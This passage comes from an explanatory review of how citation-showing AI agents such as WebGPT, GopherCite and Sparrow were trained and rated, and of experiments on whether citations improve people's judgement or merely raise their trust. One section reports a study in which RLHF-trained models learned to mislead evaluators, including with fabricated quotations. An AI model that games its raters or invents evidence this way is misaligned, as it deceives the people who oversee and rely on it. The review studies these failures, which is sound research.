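Differences in scoring explain little of this gain. Nakano and colleagues used people to score WebGPT and an automatic judge to score GPT-3. The judge was a smaller GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues had trained on human ratings, and its ratings of GPT-3's answers closely matched people's. With the standard prompt, it rated 20.6% of the answers true, and people rated 20.4% true. With the better prompt, the figures were 57.2% and 58.1%. The judge was less reliable on long or heavily qualified answers, so OpenAI used people for WebGPT.

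OpenAI also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens (word fragments) and deleted any unfinished sentence at the end. This accidentally left 74 empty answers across the three sizes of WebGPT, which the scorers counted as true but uninformative. Even if all 74 had come from the largest model, they would account for only 9 points of the 75% it scored for true answers, and they could not have raised the 54% it scored for answers that were both true and informative. Cutting the answers may also have helped by removing later false statements.

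The choice of questions put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues had tested draft questions on its largest version and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. This process produced 437 of the 817 questions. On the 380 they wrote without this filter, GPT-3's average truth score was 0.28, compared with 0.21 on the full set. That difference is much too small to explain WebGPT's lead.

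WebGPT's improvement is probably real, but GopherCite's training didn't produce one. Nakano and colleagues think WebGPT learned to prefer reliable sources, partly because Bing filters its results and partly because they asked for trustworthy references in their instructions. DeepMind did nothing comparable for GopherCite, which used whatever pages Google returned. This could explain the difference, and it fits Lin and colleagues' earlier suggestion that retrieval could help if models avoided unreliable sources. It doesn't explain the Red Bull and *Fahrenheit 451* answers, though, because their source pages were accurate.

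Their rules for support also differed. OpenAI's raters could accept a claim as common knowledge, but DeepMind's required a convincing quotation. When asked about smashing a mirror, WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry if you did it on purpose. Readers can see that this is reasonable without a source. Under GopherCite's rules, the same answer would have needed a page to quote, and a page about superstitions would have been easier to find. Menick and colleagues suggest that letting an agent argue from common sense could ease the problem.

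WebGPT could also write its own searches and collect passages from several pages, so it had a chance to find a correction after finding a myth. GopherCite supported its answer with one quotation and sent the user's question to Google unchanged, so a question that assumed something false was likely to bring back pages that repeated the assumption. GopherCite had also spent most of its training cycles on short factual questions, where copying a phrase from the page is usually right, but the same habit leads it to repeat the advertising slogan and answer "wings" to a question about Red Bull.

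No experiment separates these explanations. The two agents differed in their base models, search engines, training questions and raters, and WebGPT chose from 64 answers while GopherCite chose from 16. Different people also scored them using different procedures, so the gap between 54% and 22% does not precisely measure how much better WebGPT was. It is safer to compare each agent with its own starting model. By that comparison, WebGPT gained about 33 points and GopherCite gained one. The difference in raters' rules seems the most likely reason for at least part of this disparity, because it would explain why GopherCite failed even when its sources were accurate.

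WebGPT was still well behind the person in the last row of the table, who gave true and informative answers to 87% of a sample of 250 questions, with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes per question. Both could search the web, so a lack of access to sources doesn't fully explain WebGPT's remaining errors.

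## Cited evidence in conversation: the Sparrow study

GopherCite answers each question separately, but people in conversation ask follow-up questions that make no sense alone. Glaese and colleagues adapted GopherCite's method to conversation in Sparrow. One user asked Sparrow for the speed of light and then asked "How about in water?" Sparrow answered 225,000 kilometres per second and showed a passage about refraction from a page by the company Olympus. The researchers measured how often the evidence supported Sparrow's answers and, on a smaller scale, how often the answers were true.

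### How Sparrow produces a reply

DeepMind built Sparrow from a language model called Chinchilla. The model receives the conversation as a script with parts for the user, Sparrow, a search query and a search result. It can write a reply or a query, depending on which part comes next. To produce one reply, Sparrow goes through five steps:

1. The model writes four answers without searching.
2. It writes two search queries, which the software sends to Google.
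3. The software takes two results for each query and cuts a fragment of up to 500 characters from each page.
4. The model writes one answer from each of the four fragments.
5. The reward models score all eight answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

The software cuts each fragment around the snippet that Google displays under a search result. If it can't match the snippet to the page, it uses the snippet alone. Fragments are short because the model can take in only 2,048 tokens at once, and the whole conversation counts toward that limit.

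Unlike GopherCite, Sparrow receives the passage before it answers, so it can't pick one to fit an answer it has already given. But it can still give an answer that the passage doesn't support. When a user asked who invented "IDA", a method for training AI, Sparrow's evidence was a history of the International Dyslexia Association, and it named the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who did not invent the method.

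Sparrow also writes its own search queries. Its instructions include an example in which a user asks what year Big Ben was moved from Paris. The example query is just "big ben", and the reply corrects the user. Sparrow doesn't always correct false premises, though. When asked whether Martians had manipulated Obama with electromagnetic waves or ultrasound, it once replied that it didn't understand the question. Another time it answered that they used electromagnetic waves, and cited an article about tiny medical sensors.

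Selecting a response also determines whether the user sees a source. The preference model tends to give high scores to factual answers with clear supporting evidence and to small talk without evidence, and lower scores to answers with poor or unnecessary evidence. Sparrow's rules also affect the selection through the combined score described earlier.

### What the raters judged

Sparrow's raters were native English speakers in Britain with at least an undergraduate degree. In the most common task, they saw an unfinished conversation and four possible replies, two with evidence and two without. Before the replies appeared, they said whether the AI should search the internet. They then answered two questions about each reply:

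| Reply | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| With evidence | Is it plausible? | Does the evidence convince you that the answer is correct? |
| Without evidence | Is it plausible? | Could quotations from the internet support it? |

Finally, raters picked the best reply. Their choices taught the preference model which answers people like, which searches help and when evidence is worth showing. Glaese and colleagues collected about 50,000 comparisons for Sparrow and reused another 23,412 from GopherCite. They also trained the preference model to predict whether raters would find an answer both supported and plausible.

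Raters choosing the best of three replies in the main tests agreed 67% of the time, which the researchers call fairly low. As with WebGPT, there is no comparable figure for raters who saw no evidence.

### The 78% result

The main test began with 200 user messages, half of them questions from ELI5 and half from conversations in which people had asked Sparrow factual questions. Raters found Sparrow's answers supported and plausible 78% of the time when they thought a reply needed evidence and Sparrow showed some.

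DeepMind announced this as the success rate "when asked a factual question", but the 78% leaves out factual questions that Sparrow answered without evidence. It showed evidence on only 84% of the turns that needed it. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all these turns on which the agent gave a supported and plausible answer with its evidence:

0.78 × 0.84 ≈ 0.66

The table shows the same calculation for the other versions Glaese and colleagues tested. The "prompted" versions are Chinchilla with instructions and example conversations but no further training. The "supervised" versions learned to imitate replies that raters preferred.

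| Version | Supported and plausible when evidence shown | Evidence shown when needed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, best of 8 (Sparrow) | 78% | 84% | 66% |
| Supervised, best of 8 | 76% | 91% | 69% |
| Prompted, best of 8 | 71% | 88% | 62% |
| Prompted, chooses whether to search | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 68% | 87% | 59% |
| Prompted, always searches | 61% | 100% | 61% |
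| Supervised, chooses whether to search | 57% | 84% | 48% |

Ranking by the product moves the supervised version with reranking ahead of Sparrow, 69% to 66%. The prompted version that always searches rises from sixth place to fourth, and Sparrow's lead over it shrinks from 17 points to about 5.

Neither difference is large enough to be sure of the order. The paper describes its margins of error as 90% confidence intervals, but they are too narrow. For Sparrow's 78%, measured on 220 turns, the margin given is 2.8 points. That is one standard error:

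√(0.78 × 0.22 / 220) ≈ 0.028

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or about 4.6 points, either side. The gap between 78% and 76% is well within the uncertainty, and so is the 5-point lead over the version that always searches, but the 17-point lead exceeds it.

The product is a harsh measure because it counts every answer without evidence as a failure. Glaese and colleagues found that in 51% of the cases where raters had asked for evidence and Sparrow showed none, the raters changed their minds after reading the reply and agreed that evidence would not have been useful. In some of the other cases, Sparrow had correctly declined to give medical advice. If we exclude the cases where raters changed their minds, Sparrow's score rises from 66% to about 71%. The same adjustment would raise the supervised version's score to about 72%, although the researchers don't report how often raters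 changed their minds about its replies.

The 78% has the opposite fault because it excludes some difficult questions. When every search result was poor, Sparrow tended to choose an answer without evidence, and those answers were not counted. The version that always searches could not do this, so its 61% includes questions for which Google returned nothing useful.

Reranking again accounts for much of the improvement. Choosing among eight answers raised the supervised version from 57% to 76%. Even Chinchilla without further training reached 71% with reranking, although this still depended on human feedback because the ranking model was trained on raters' choices.

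### Knowing when to cite

A dialogue agent also has to recognise when a reply needs no source, as when a user asks "How are you?" To test this, Glaese and colleagues added 100 conversational questions to the factual ones. Over 631 turns, Sparrow and the raters agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to show evidence. In about 7% of turns, the raters wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, which leaves at most 3% in which it showed evidence they thought unnecessary.

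The researchers consider this a strong result because they had not trained Sparrow directly on the raters' answers to the question about searching. Sparrow learned when to cite from the raters' choices between replies. The agreement does not measure the quality of the evidence, since a turn counts as a success even if Sparrow cites an irrelevant page.

### Preferred but no better supported

Glaese and colleagues also compared Sparrow with GopherCite on GopherCite's own 121 ELI5 questions, using its rating procedure. GopherCite chose from 16 candidate answers per question, while Sparrow chose from four and had to search every time. Raters judged 54% of Sparrow's answers supported and plausible, against 59% of GopherCite's. Each figure has a 90% margin of about 7.5 points, so the two roughly tied. But when raters compared the answers directly, they preferred Sparrow's 63% of the time (90% interval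 56% to 70%).

So raters can clearly prefer one agent's answers without finding them better supported. The researchers don't explain the preference. Sparrow may have written clearer or more complete answers, and it started from a different language model. Sparrow learns mostly from raters' preferences, and an agent can become more popular with raters without getting better at citing.

Sparrow's drop from 78% in the main test to 54% here also shows how much the score depends on the test. These questions were all from ELI5, Sparrow had fewer answers to choose from, and it could not avoid a poor search result by answering without one. GopherCite's score on the same questions was also eight points higher in its own study (67%) than in Sparrow's.

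### Were the answers true?

Since raters judged only whether the evidence convinced them, some of the researchers checked the facts themselves. They asked people to hold 200 conversations of factual questions and follow-ups, 100 with Sparrow and 100 with prompted Chinchilla, which could not search. The researchers rated each reply as true, mostly true, unsure, mostly false or false, using general knowledge and outside sources. They ignored Sparrow's evidence at this stage and left out replies they were unsure about or that made no checkable claims.

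| | Prompted Chinchilla, no search | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| True or mostly true | 63% | 82% |
| True | 44% | 63% |
| Conversations rated trustworthy or very trustworthy | 54% | 69% |
| Conversations rated very trustworthy | 23% | 34% |

By the looser standard, the share of false replies fell from 37% to 18%. This 19-point drop is too large to be a sampling accident. Even if the margins reported for these figures are also single standard errors, the 90% interval runs from about 10 to 28 points. Accounting for several replies coming from the same conversation would widen the interval somewhat.

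The results also call for caution because the people scoring the answers had built the system, and they don't report hiding which agent wrote each reply. Only Sparrow's replies came with evidence, so they would have been easy to recognise. The participants also chose their own questions, so the two agents did not answer the same ones. Glaese and colleagues call the check small-scale and say that anyone looking for false answers from Sparrow can easily find them.

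In one example from the Sparrow paper, the agent was asked for 5,314 minus 315 and answered 5,099 instead of 4,999. In another, it was asked what happened in the US on January 6, 2022. It described a violent protest in support of the Democratic Party and cited a CNN timeline of the attack on the Capitol, which took place a year earlier. A reader who saw only the name of the source might well have believed the answer.

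The researchers also tried Sparrow on several questions that GopherCite had got wrong. Sparrow did not repeat GopherCite's claim that Red Bull gives you wings, and in one attempt answered "Energy and sugar". But although it searched with its own queries and read the evidence before answering, it still presented fiction and superstition as fact. It said that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, citing an essay about *Fahrenheit 451*, and when asked what the lines on a palm mean, it repeated a palm-reading guide.

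The Sparrow paper doesn't give the share of supported answers that were false, a useful figure that we do have for GopherCite on TruthfulQA. The researchers rated both the answers and the evidence in these conversations and published the transcripts, but they reported totals only for correctness. The share can't be calculated from the 78% and the 82%, because those figures come from different conversations and different judges.

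### Did people trust it more?

After each of these conversations, participants rated the AI's trustworthiness on a seven-option scale. They rated Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy 69% of the time, compared with 54% for prompted Chinchilla. Each participant talked to both agents, and the software delayed every reply by at least six seconds so that differences in speed would not affect the ratings.

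The evidence for this increase is weaker than for the gain in accuracy. The reported margins of 6.3 and 6.4 points are probably standard errors from between 50 and 60 ratings per agent. If they were 90% intervals, they would require about 150 ratings per agent, but people held only 100 conversations with each. If they are standard errors, the 90% interval for the 15-point increase runs from about zero to 30 points.

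Sparrow's answers were more accurate, so an increase in trust isn't a problem in itself. But people should have trusted it more in the conversations where it was right, and the totals don't show whether they did. Participants may have trusted it because of its accuracy, the sources on the screen, or its manner.

### What the study can't separate

Sparrow differs from prompted Chinchilla in at least four ways: it searches the web, was trained with human feedback, chooses among eight answers, and shows its sources. The conversations tested these changes together, so we can't attribute the 19 points to any one of them. Glaese and colleagues claim only "some evidence" that conditioning answers on search results and training for good evidence made Sparrow more correct.

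Two other tests in the paper separate some of the causes. In the first, the researchers gave trivia questions to the same models with and without search, and checked whether each reply contained the right answer. Search greatly improved accuracy for most groups of questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but made little difference on Quiz Bowl, the hardest of the three collections. This comparison isolates how much reading a page helps the agent, although the scoring may exaggerate the benefit. Sparrow often copies text from its evidence, and a reply that copies a whole sentence is more likely to contain the expected words.

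In the second test, the models answered the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without searching. Both supervised training and reinforcement learning improved on prompted Chinchilla, so training made the model better at picking true answers even without search results. The raters who supplied the training data had seen evidence beside many of the replies, but the model might have improved just as much if they hadn't.

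| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow and prompted Chinchilla in conversation | Search, training, reranking and visible sources | 82% true or mostly true, against 63% |
| The same model with and without search | Search | More correct answers on two of three trivia collections |
| Trained and prompted models, neither searching | Training | Better multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA |
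| Agents trained by raters who did and did not see sources | What the raters saw | Not tested |

### The missing experiment

To fill in the last row, a developer would start with one language model, one search tool and one set of candidate answers. Only half the raters would see the source beside each answer. The developer would train a separate reward model on each group's judgements, then a separate agent with each reward model. Both agents would search the same way. Fact-checkers who didn't know which agent had written an answer would then count how many were true.

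The test would have to be much larger than Sparrow's. For two agents that are right about a share *p* of the time, the number of answers needed from each to detect a difference *d* is roughly

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If *p* is 80% and *d* is 5 points, fact-checkers would have to examine about 1,000 answers from each agent. The developer would also have to decide whether to give each group of raters the same number of comparisons or the same budget. Reading sources takes time, so raters who saw none could probably judge more answers for the same money, and the extra judgements might make up for some of their mistakes.

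DeepMind had some of what was needed. It collected 6,094 comparisons of replies without evidence and trained a second preference model only on such replies. But those raters judged different replies, and DeepMind used both models' scores together to train Sparrow's answers.

No later study appears to have run the full experiment, though several have tested parts of it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied the raters by giving people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it displayed only search results and evidence. This supports the first step of the argument for showing sources to raters. The researchers did not train agents on the two kinds of judgement, so it is still unclear from this study whether better ratings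 lead to truer answers.

Other researchers have changed the reward model's inputs and left the raters' judgements unchanged. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) concerns models that answer questions about pictures. In early trials, the reward model sometimes failed to detect when an answer described things that weren't in the picture. The researchers therefore trained a second reward model on the same human preferences and also gave it written captions of the picture. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023) similarly compares an ordinary reward model with one that can use outside tools. Both designs test whether facts help a reward model use human judgements. If the raters were fooled, their mistakes would still be in the training data.

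*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes the closest design, an experiment in which the question, the search and the retrieved documents are all fixed, and the agent learns only to write the final answer. Its reward depends on how well the documents support that answer, with no separate reward for being correct. Any change must therefore come from how the agent uses evidence, which the Sparrow study doesn't isolate. The experiment also tests whether the agent learns to pass off copies as independent confirmation. If every document repeats a single original source, an honest answer can't earn more than a middling score, so a higher score suggests that the agent has learned to do this. But because a model replaces the human raters, the experiment can't show what people would have taught the agent.

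Interest in the human version may have faded for the same reason. *EvidenceRL* (2026) describes human feedback as a poor guide to factual accuracy, because it often rewards plausible-sounding answers over verifiable ones, and notes that recent work has replaced it with automated signals. That criticism applies most clearly to raters who have nothing to check an answer against. The missing experiment would measure how far it applies to raters who can see the sources.

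## Experiments on people: do citations improve judgement or only raise trust?

People rated Sparrow more trustworthy than a model that couldn't search or show sources, but the two agents differed in too many ways to attribute this to the sources. Other researchers have kept the answers or claims the same and changed what people saw beside them. Some measured trust (how highly people rate an answer), and others measured judgement (how well people tell true from false).

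An experiment that measures only trust can't show whether citations improve judgement, because trust can rise without judgement improving. Suppose a reader accepts 80% of true answers and 40% of false ones. If citations raise these figures to 90% and 45%, the reader trusts answers more but is still only twice as likely to accept a true answer as a false one. If citations instead leave the first figure at 80% and cut the second to 20%, the reader's judgement has improved even though trust has fallen.

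### How much links raise trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested trust among 4,927 people who roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results. Five answers were about policy debates, such as whether more gun control would reduce crime. The other four covered inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and the effects of climate change.

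The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups, and every group read the same text. One group of 814 saw the answers with the links removed, and another of 785 saw them with clickable links. The other four groups also saw the answers without links, but with some other change, such as coloured highlighting of doubtful statements or a line giving the share of users who had found the information helpful.

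After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the "biased" score and averaged all five. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend.

| Comparison | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links, compared with no links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
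| One invalid link, compared with all links valid | −0.021 | −0.008 |
| Highlighting, compared with none | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Highlighting only doubtful statements, compared with highlighting well-supported ones too | −0.338 | −0.490 |
| Low helpfulness figure, compared with a high one | −0.213 | −0.286 |

Links raised trust by less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Li and Aral report a standard error of 0.020, but that treats one person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people. They also randomly shuffled people between groups 500 times to see how often chance produced a difference this large, which gave a *p*-value of 0.030. That implies a standard error of about 0.04 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.17 points. So links probably raise trust, but the effect could be very small.

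To test invalid links, the researchers took seven of the nine answers and altered one link in each. The new link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each person in the link group saw three altered answers, chosen at random, and four intact ones. They trusted the altered answers 0.021 points less, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. Their design supports a narrower claim, that people don't react when one link in an answer is bad, and gives little evidence about answers whose links are all bad. The result for irrelevant links is also imprecise because it rests on only two answers. Its 95% interval is about −0.14 to +0.12, so an irrelevant link could have cancelled the whole benefit of having links.

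The two answers that the researchers left unaltered already contained mistakes. Google's answer about fighting inflation recommended more government spending and lower taxes, which are measures against deflation, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links still significantly raised trust on this question, although anyone who read the article's title could have spotted the error. (They also did so for the questions about AI and jobs and about civilian oversight of police, but not for the other six.)

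Few participants seem to have opened the sources. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer and made 0.33 more clicks per answer than people who didn't. The software counted every click on the page, including those needed to fill in the ratings, so the count doesn't show how many people opened a source. Even if every extra click was on a link, participants opened only about one link for every three answers. This is a loose estimate, because some groups without links differed from each other by more than 0.33 clicks.

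Participants did react to warnings in the answer itself. Before the experiment, they learned that orange highlighting meant Google had found conflicting content or nothing relevant, and orange highlighting alone lowered trust far more than links raised it. So participants took missing support into account when it was marked, but most didn't check for it themselves.

### Why a second experiment seems to disagree

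*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that bad citations lowered trust. Each of the 303 participants asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and got answers of up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations depending on the group. The researchers found the citations by searching Google for the text of the finished answer, so even the "valid" ones were only pages on the same subject. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the researchers replaced every address with one taken from an earlier participant's question.

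On a scale from 1 to 10, trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant. After adjusting for participants' age, politics and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points and that answers with random citations scored 0.268 points lower than those with valid ones. By these estimates, answers with random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than those with none, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

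| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The same nine for everyone | Ten of each participant's own |
| What the reader saw | Clickable links | A number that revealed a web address when the mouse passed over it |
| Bad citations | One link per answer, broken or irrelevant | Every citation, from an unrelated question |
| Comparison of good and bad | The same person saw both | Different people saw each |
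| Effect of citations on trust | +0.091 on a 7-point scale | +0.394 on a 10-point scale |
| Effect of bad citations on trust | −0.021, not significant | −0.268, reported as significant |

The obvious explanation is that Ding and colleagues made their bad citations much worse, but that could matter only if people checked them. A reader who checks one citation will always discover the problem if all of them are random, but may miss it if only one is bad. Random and valid citations looked identical until someone moved the mouse over the number, and participants did that for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%.

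That is too few to explain the drop. If the whole 0.268-point loss came from the tenth of answers that people checked, those answers would each have had to lose about

0.268 / 0.098 ≈ 2.7 points

But answers with random citations that people checked still averaged 7.55, about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. People who had checked a random citation also didn't trust the agent's later answers any less. Most of the loss must therefore have another cause, most likely that the two groups happened to contain different people.

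The paper's analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes this more plausible. In Li and Aral's experiment, doing so made the standard error about half what it should have been. If the same is true here, the 0.394-point gain from citations would be about 2.2 standard errors from zero and still just significant. The 0.268-point loss would be about 1.5 standard errors, which is not significant.

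The two experiments may not conflict. In both, citations raised trust modestly and few people examined them. Li and Aral's experiment is the better test of whether people notice bad links, because each person rated answers with and without them. However, Li and Aral made the bad links harder to notice.

Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. They interpret checking as a sign of distrust, in line with a theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. The experiment can't show whether suspicion led people to check or whether the address they saw made them suspicious. More citations encouraged checking. Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one.

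### Telling true claims from false ones

To measure judgement, researchers need statements they already know to be true or false. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, used 200 claims that people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Eighty people recruited online each judged 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit.

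The researchers split them into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claim. A second also saw ten passages that a search program retrieved from Wikipedia. A third saw a short paragraph in which ChatGPT, running the 2023 model GPT-3.5, used those passages to argue that the claim was true or false. A fourth saw two such paragraphs, one arguing each side. The fifth saw ChatGPT's verdict with citations and the ten passages, which is closest to what an agent that cites evidence shows.

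ChatGPT gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly, split by whether ChatGPT was right about them. The overall figures in the last two rows are weighted averages of the other columns.

| What people saw | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
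| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Explanations on both sides | 73% | 56% | about 69% |
| ChatGPT's explanation, with citations and passages | 87% | 43% | about 77% |

Seeing the passages raised accuracy from 59% to 73%. This is good evidence that people judge claims better when they can see source material, which is the first step in the case for citing. Participants took about two and a half minutes per claim.

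With ChatGPT's explanation, people reached the same average accuracy in one minute, but they mostly agreed with it whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, they did worse than chance. Many said they found the explanation convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

Adding the passages to the explanation did little to correct this. When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who saw both judged it correctly 43% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw only the explanation and 54% for those who saw only the passages. With only 16 people per group, neither difference is statistically significant. People who saw both spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, slightly longer than those who saw only the passages, so they probably did read the passages. Seeing a verdict may lead people to interpret the evidence in its favour.

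This matters for how a developer collects ratings, because raters usually see the agent's answer together with its evidence. The developer could instead have them read the evidence and form a view before seeing the answer. Jain and colleagues found that people trusted an AI fact-checker more appropriately when it showed only evidence, which gives some support to this approach.

Si and colleagues conclude that reading the passages is still more reliable than reading an explanation, but that depends on how often the model is right. If *m* is the share of claims that the model gets right and people's accuracy in each column stays the same, explanations do better than passages when

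0.87*m* + 0.35(1 − *m*) > 0.79*m* + 0.54(1 − *m*)

This holds when *m* is above about 70%. For a model that is right 95% of the time, people would judge 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. Models have improved much since 2023, so explanations may now give better average results. But people would still accept about two thirds of the model's wrong verdicts, which are the mistakes raters need to catch. A stronger model's mistakes might also be harder to spot, which would change both columns.

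### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

ChatGPT's explanations in that experiment came from a fixed model. In RLHF, the agent changes in response to people's judgements. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measures how this training affects people's ability to judge the agent's answers.

In the main task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators saw the argument and the passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they were judging. The researchers ran this experiment twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one trained on votes by users of a public website that compares chatbots. In a third experiment, programmers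 judged code, and the reward depended on whether a program passed two simple tests, which imitated how people tend to check code.

| Task and reward | Rise in share of answers people accepted | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, public votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
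| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so people were accepting more answers without good reason. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. A rise like the one in accepted wrong answers, from 41% to 65%, would cancel the benefit of showing sources in the invented example with 100 answers.

The evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and about three quarters of them made more mistakes afterwards, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase. When the researchers rewarded models for correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that reinforcement learning itself wasn't the cause either.

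In one example, the question was about redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. After RLHF, the model supported its answer with made-up quotations about studies of the economic benefits, including growth figures and sums of money. The evaluator agreed with the answer and gave these statistics as a reason.

The evaluators could have looked for those quotations in the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. People who have access to a source may not have time to use it. A short, exact quotation of the kind GopherCite shows would have made the check much quicker.

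Careful rating didn't prevent the problem either, since the people whose judgements produced the first row had no time limit and were told to do their best. The experiment doesn't compare arguments with and without evidence, so it can't show whether sources made the evaluators easier or harder to mislead. It also used small models, with about 7 billion parameters. A stronger model might gain more reward by answering correctly, so training might encourage persuasion less.

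### Does an opponent help the judge?

An opponent might expose a model that misleads people by selecting its evidence. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* tests this with people in place of models, because the strongest AI available in 2023 was not yet a skilled debater.

The questions concerned science fiction stories that the judge could not read. Two debaters who had read the story defended different answers, one of them correct. In each round, each debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations. The software highlighted quotations that matched the story exactly, so the judge knew they were real. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

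Judges received a score, where *p* is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they had continued:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

A judge who said 50% immediately would score −1, while one who reached 90% for the correct answer after two continuations would score about −0.25. The formula rewards honest probabilities and subtracts a little for each extra round.

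For comparison, other judges dealt with a single adviser, who argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The adviser could write and quote twice as much per round, so the totals matched. The researchers also repeated both setups with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

| Who argued | Sessions | Correct judgements | Newly quoted characters per round | Average rounds |
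|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 84% | 362 | 2.7 |
| One person | 96 | 74% | 402 | 4.0 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 127 | 3.8 |
| One copy of GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 169 | 4.2 |

Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% of the time with a single human adviser. The highest achievable score was probably around 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers marked as correct. The paper reports the ten-point difference as significant, but only barely (*p* = 0.04, with a 95% interval from about zero to 20 points). The researchers also added the single-adviser sessions partway through the project, when the mix of participants had changed.

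Judges did better with debate even though they saw less of the story, on average 3.5% compared with 5.8% when they had a single human adviser. Every quotation was genuine in both cases, so the benefit came from having someone who would object to a misleading one. When a single human adviser defended the wrong answer, judges believed it 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong judgements made with a single human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

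Judges with a single adviser would on average have scored higher by declaring 50% at the start and stopping. They were right more often than not, but they lost points for extra rounds and confident mistakes. Judges of human debates beat that score, but they too were overconfident when nearly certain. Answers they gave a probability of at least 95% were right 88% of the time.

In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. Judges could avoid this last problem by waiting for at least one reply.

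When GPT-4 did the arguing, adding an opponent made no detectable difference to judges' accuracy. The model quoted much less than people did, often repeated itself, and responded poorly to the other side. Judges were right 87% of the time when a single GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. The researchers suggest that catching the adviser in a clumsy lie gave judges strong evidence that its answer was wrong, while an honest adviser could never fully remove their doubts. Today's models argue far better, so we can infer little from these figures about how debate between them would work.

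In Si and colleagues' experiment, the explanations for both sides were a simple form of AI debate, in which each side made one statement and neither replied. Seeing both sides raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's single explanation would have been wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the single explanation would have been right. Overall, people did no better with both explanations than with the passages.

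One false claim in that experiment was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for games won. ChatGPT repeated "third" in its supporting paragraph and attributed it to Wikipedia, but correctly wrote "fifth" in its refuting paragraph. Some readers believed the supporting paragraph. A verified quotation would have shown which rank was correct, and so would a round of replies in which the other side could ask for one.

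Newer experiments address whether debate between strong models helps people more. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a positive result. The comparison with a single adviser may also exaggerate the benefit of debate for training, because a real agent is usually right much more than half the time and doesn't set out to defend its wrong answers.

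### How far these people resemble raters

Participants in the two trust experiments had little reason to check the answers, and neither team asked them to. Li and Aral paid a flat $2.40, and most participants took less than 14 minutes to read and rate nine answers. Ding and colleagues paid $2 for a task that typically took 17 minutes. WebGPT's raters spent around ten minutes comparing a single pair of answers. The trust experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to how end users behave, but a poor one to how trained raters do.

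GopherCite's raters saw the quoted sentence and had to say whether it convinced them, and they rejected almost every answer that came with a random sentence. Participants in the trust experiments would have had to open a link or hover over a number to find out that a source was bad, and no question prompted them to.

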